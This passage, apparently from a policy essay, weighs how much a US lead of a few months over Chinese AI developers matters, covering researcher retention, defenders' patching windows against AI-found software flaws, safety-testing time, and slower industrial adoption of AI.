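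In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points to causes of the American lead that have little to do with export law. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. The United States would therefore probably have kept some lead without any controls. But Qian also thinks that the shortage of computing power discourages researchers from working at Chinese companies, because they can run fewer experiments there, so some of the American advantage in talent may come from the chip controls.

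This evidence does not justify crediting the restrictions with the whole lead or treating its small size as proof that they failed. They may have added several months or almost nothing, or they may have shortened the lead, as Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest.

### When a few months matter

The case for delay is strongest in software security. Programmes such as Project Glasswing let selected defenders use a closed model to start fixing flaws before a comparable open-weight model appears. AISI estimates this "preparation time" at four to seven months, which would put an open-weight equivalent of April's Mythos Preview between August and November. However, AISI warns against applying the range to Mythos, because it was an unusually large advance that open-weight developers might take longer to match.

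Suppose defenders have found 10,000 serious flaws and can fix 2,000 a month. With a four-month lead, they would fix 8,000 before attackers had the same tool. A restriction that added one month would let them finish, and further delay would not help with these flaws. The extra time is useful only if defenders have the model. The June 2026 shutdown took Mythos 5 away from them for at least two weeks, a substantial part of such a short lead.

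A model can also be dangerous long before it matches the leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the corrected code before all users receive the update, so an attacker can study the change to find the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 managed this while six to seven months behind the leading models on Epoch's cyber tests. The remedy is to deliver updates faster, and a longer lead would have given Firefox's developers more time to arrange that.

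A lead of a few months could also matter much more if AI progress accelerates. If the best score on Epoch's index rose by 30 points a year, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 10 points instead of 5. If AI systems take over much of AI research, as Banks and Amodei expect, the gap in ability could keep growing even if a rival stayed the same number of months behind.

#### Time for caution

Anthropic's argument that a lead makes room for safety testing depends heavily on whose measurement of the lead is right. In Anthropic's example, a developer spends four months on tests. With CAISI's measured lead, the developer would still be four months ahead at release, but with Epoch's lower figure it would be level with its Chinese rivals. This assumes that Chinese developers keep their pace, and some might slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

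Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Many wanted tighter controls so that the United States could feel comfortable slowing down later. Qian suspects that no measured lead would be enough for them, because they also worry about China's electricity, data and factories. Qian may be too dismissive in saying that China is nowhere close to catching up, since a lag of four to eight months is not obviously comfortable. But supporters of restrictions who want time for caution should be able to say how many months they need and how American companies would use them.

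### When a few months may matter less

A short delay is less valuable when a country takes years to put a technology to use. Suppose an army needs three years to buy drones, train operators and change its tactics. Getting the AI model four months late would set the army back by four months at most, and perhaps not at all if the drones weren't ready. The same goes for a manufacturer that has to rebuild its production lines before AI can run them.

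Graylin and Rosenwasser compare AI to electricity, and expect countries to gain more from spreading it through their industries than from inventing the best version. They cite a projection that China will account for about 45 per cent of the value added in world manufacturing by 2030. If they are right, a slightly better American model would do little to offset that advantage. The comparison works less well for hacking, where an attacker needs only a few copies of a model and can use them immediately.

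Many customers don't need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that produced most of Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A company that finds one of these models good enough may choose it on price, even if Claude is six months ahead. That reduces the commercial value of the lead, which in turn reduces the influence that supporters of exports hope to gain from selling American AI.
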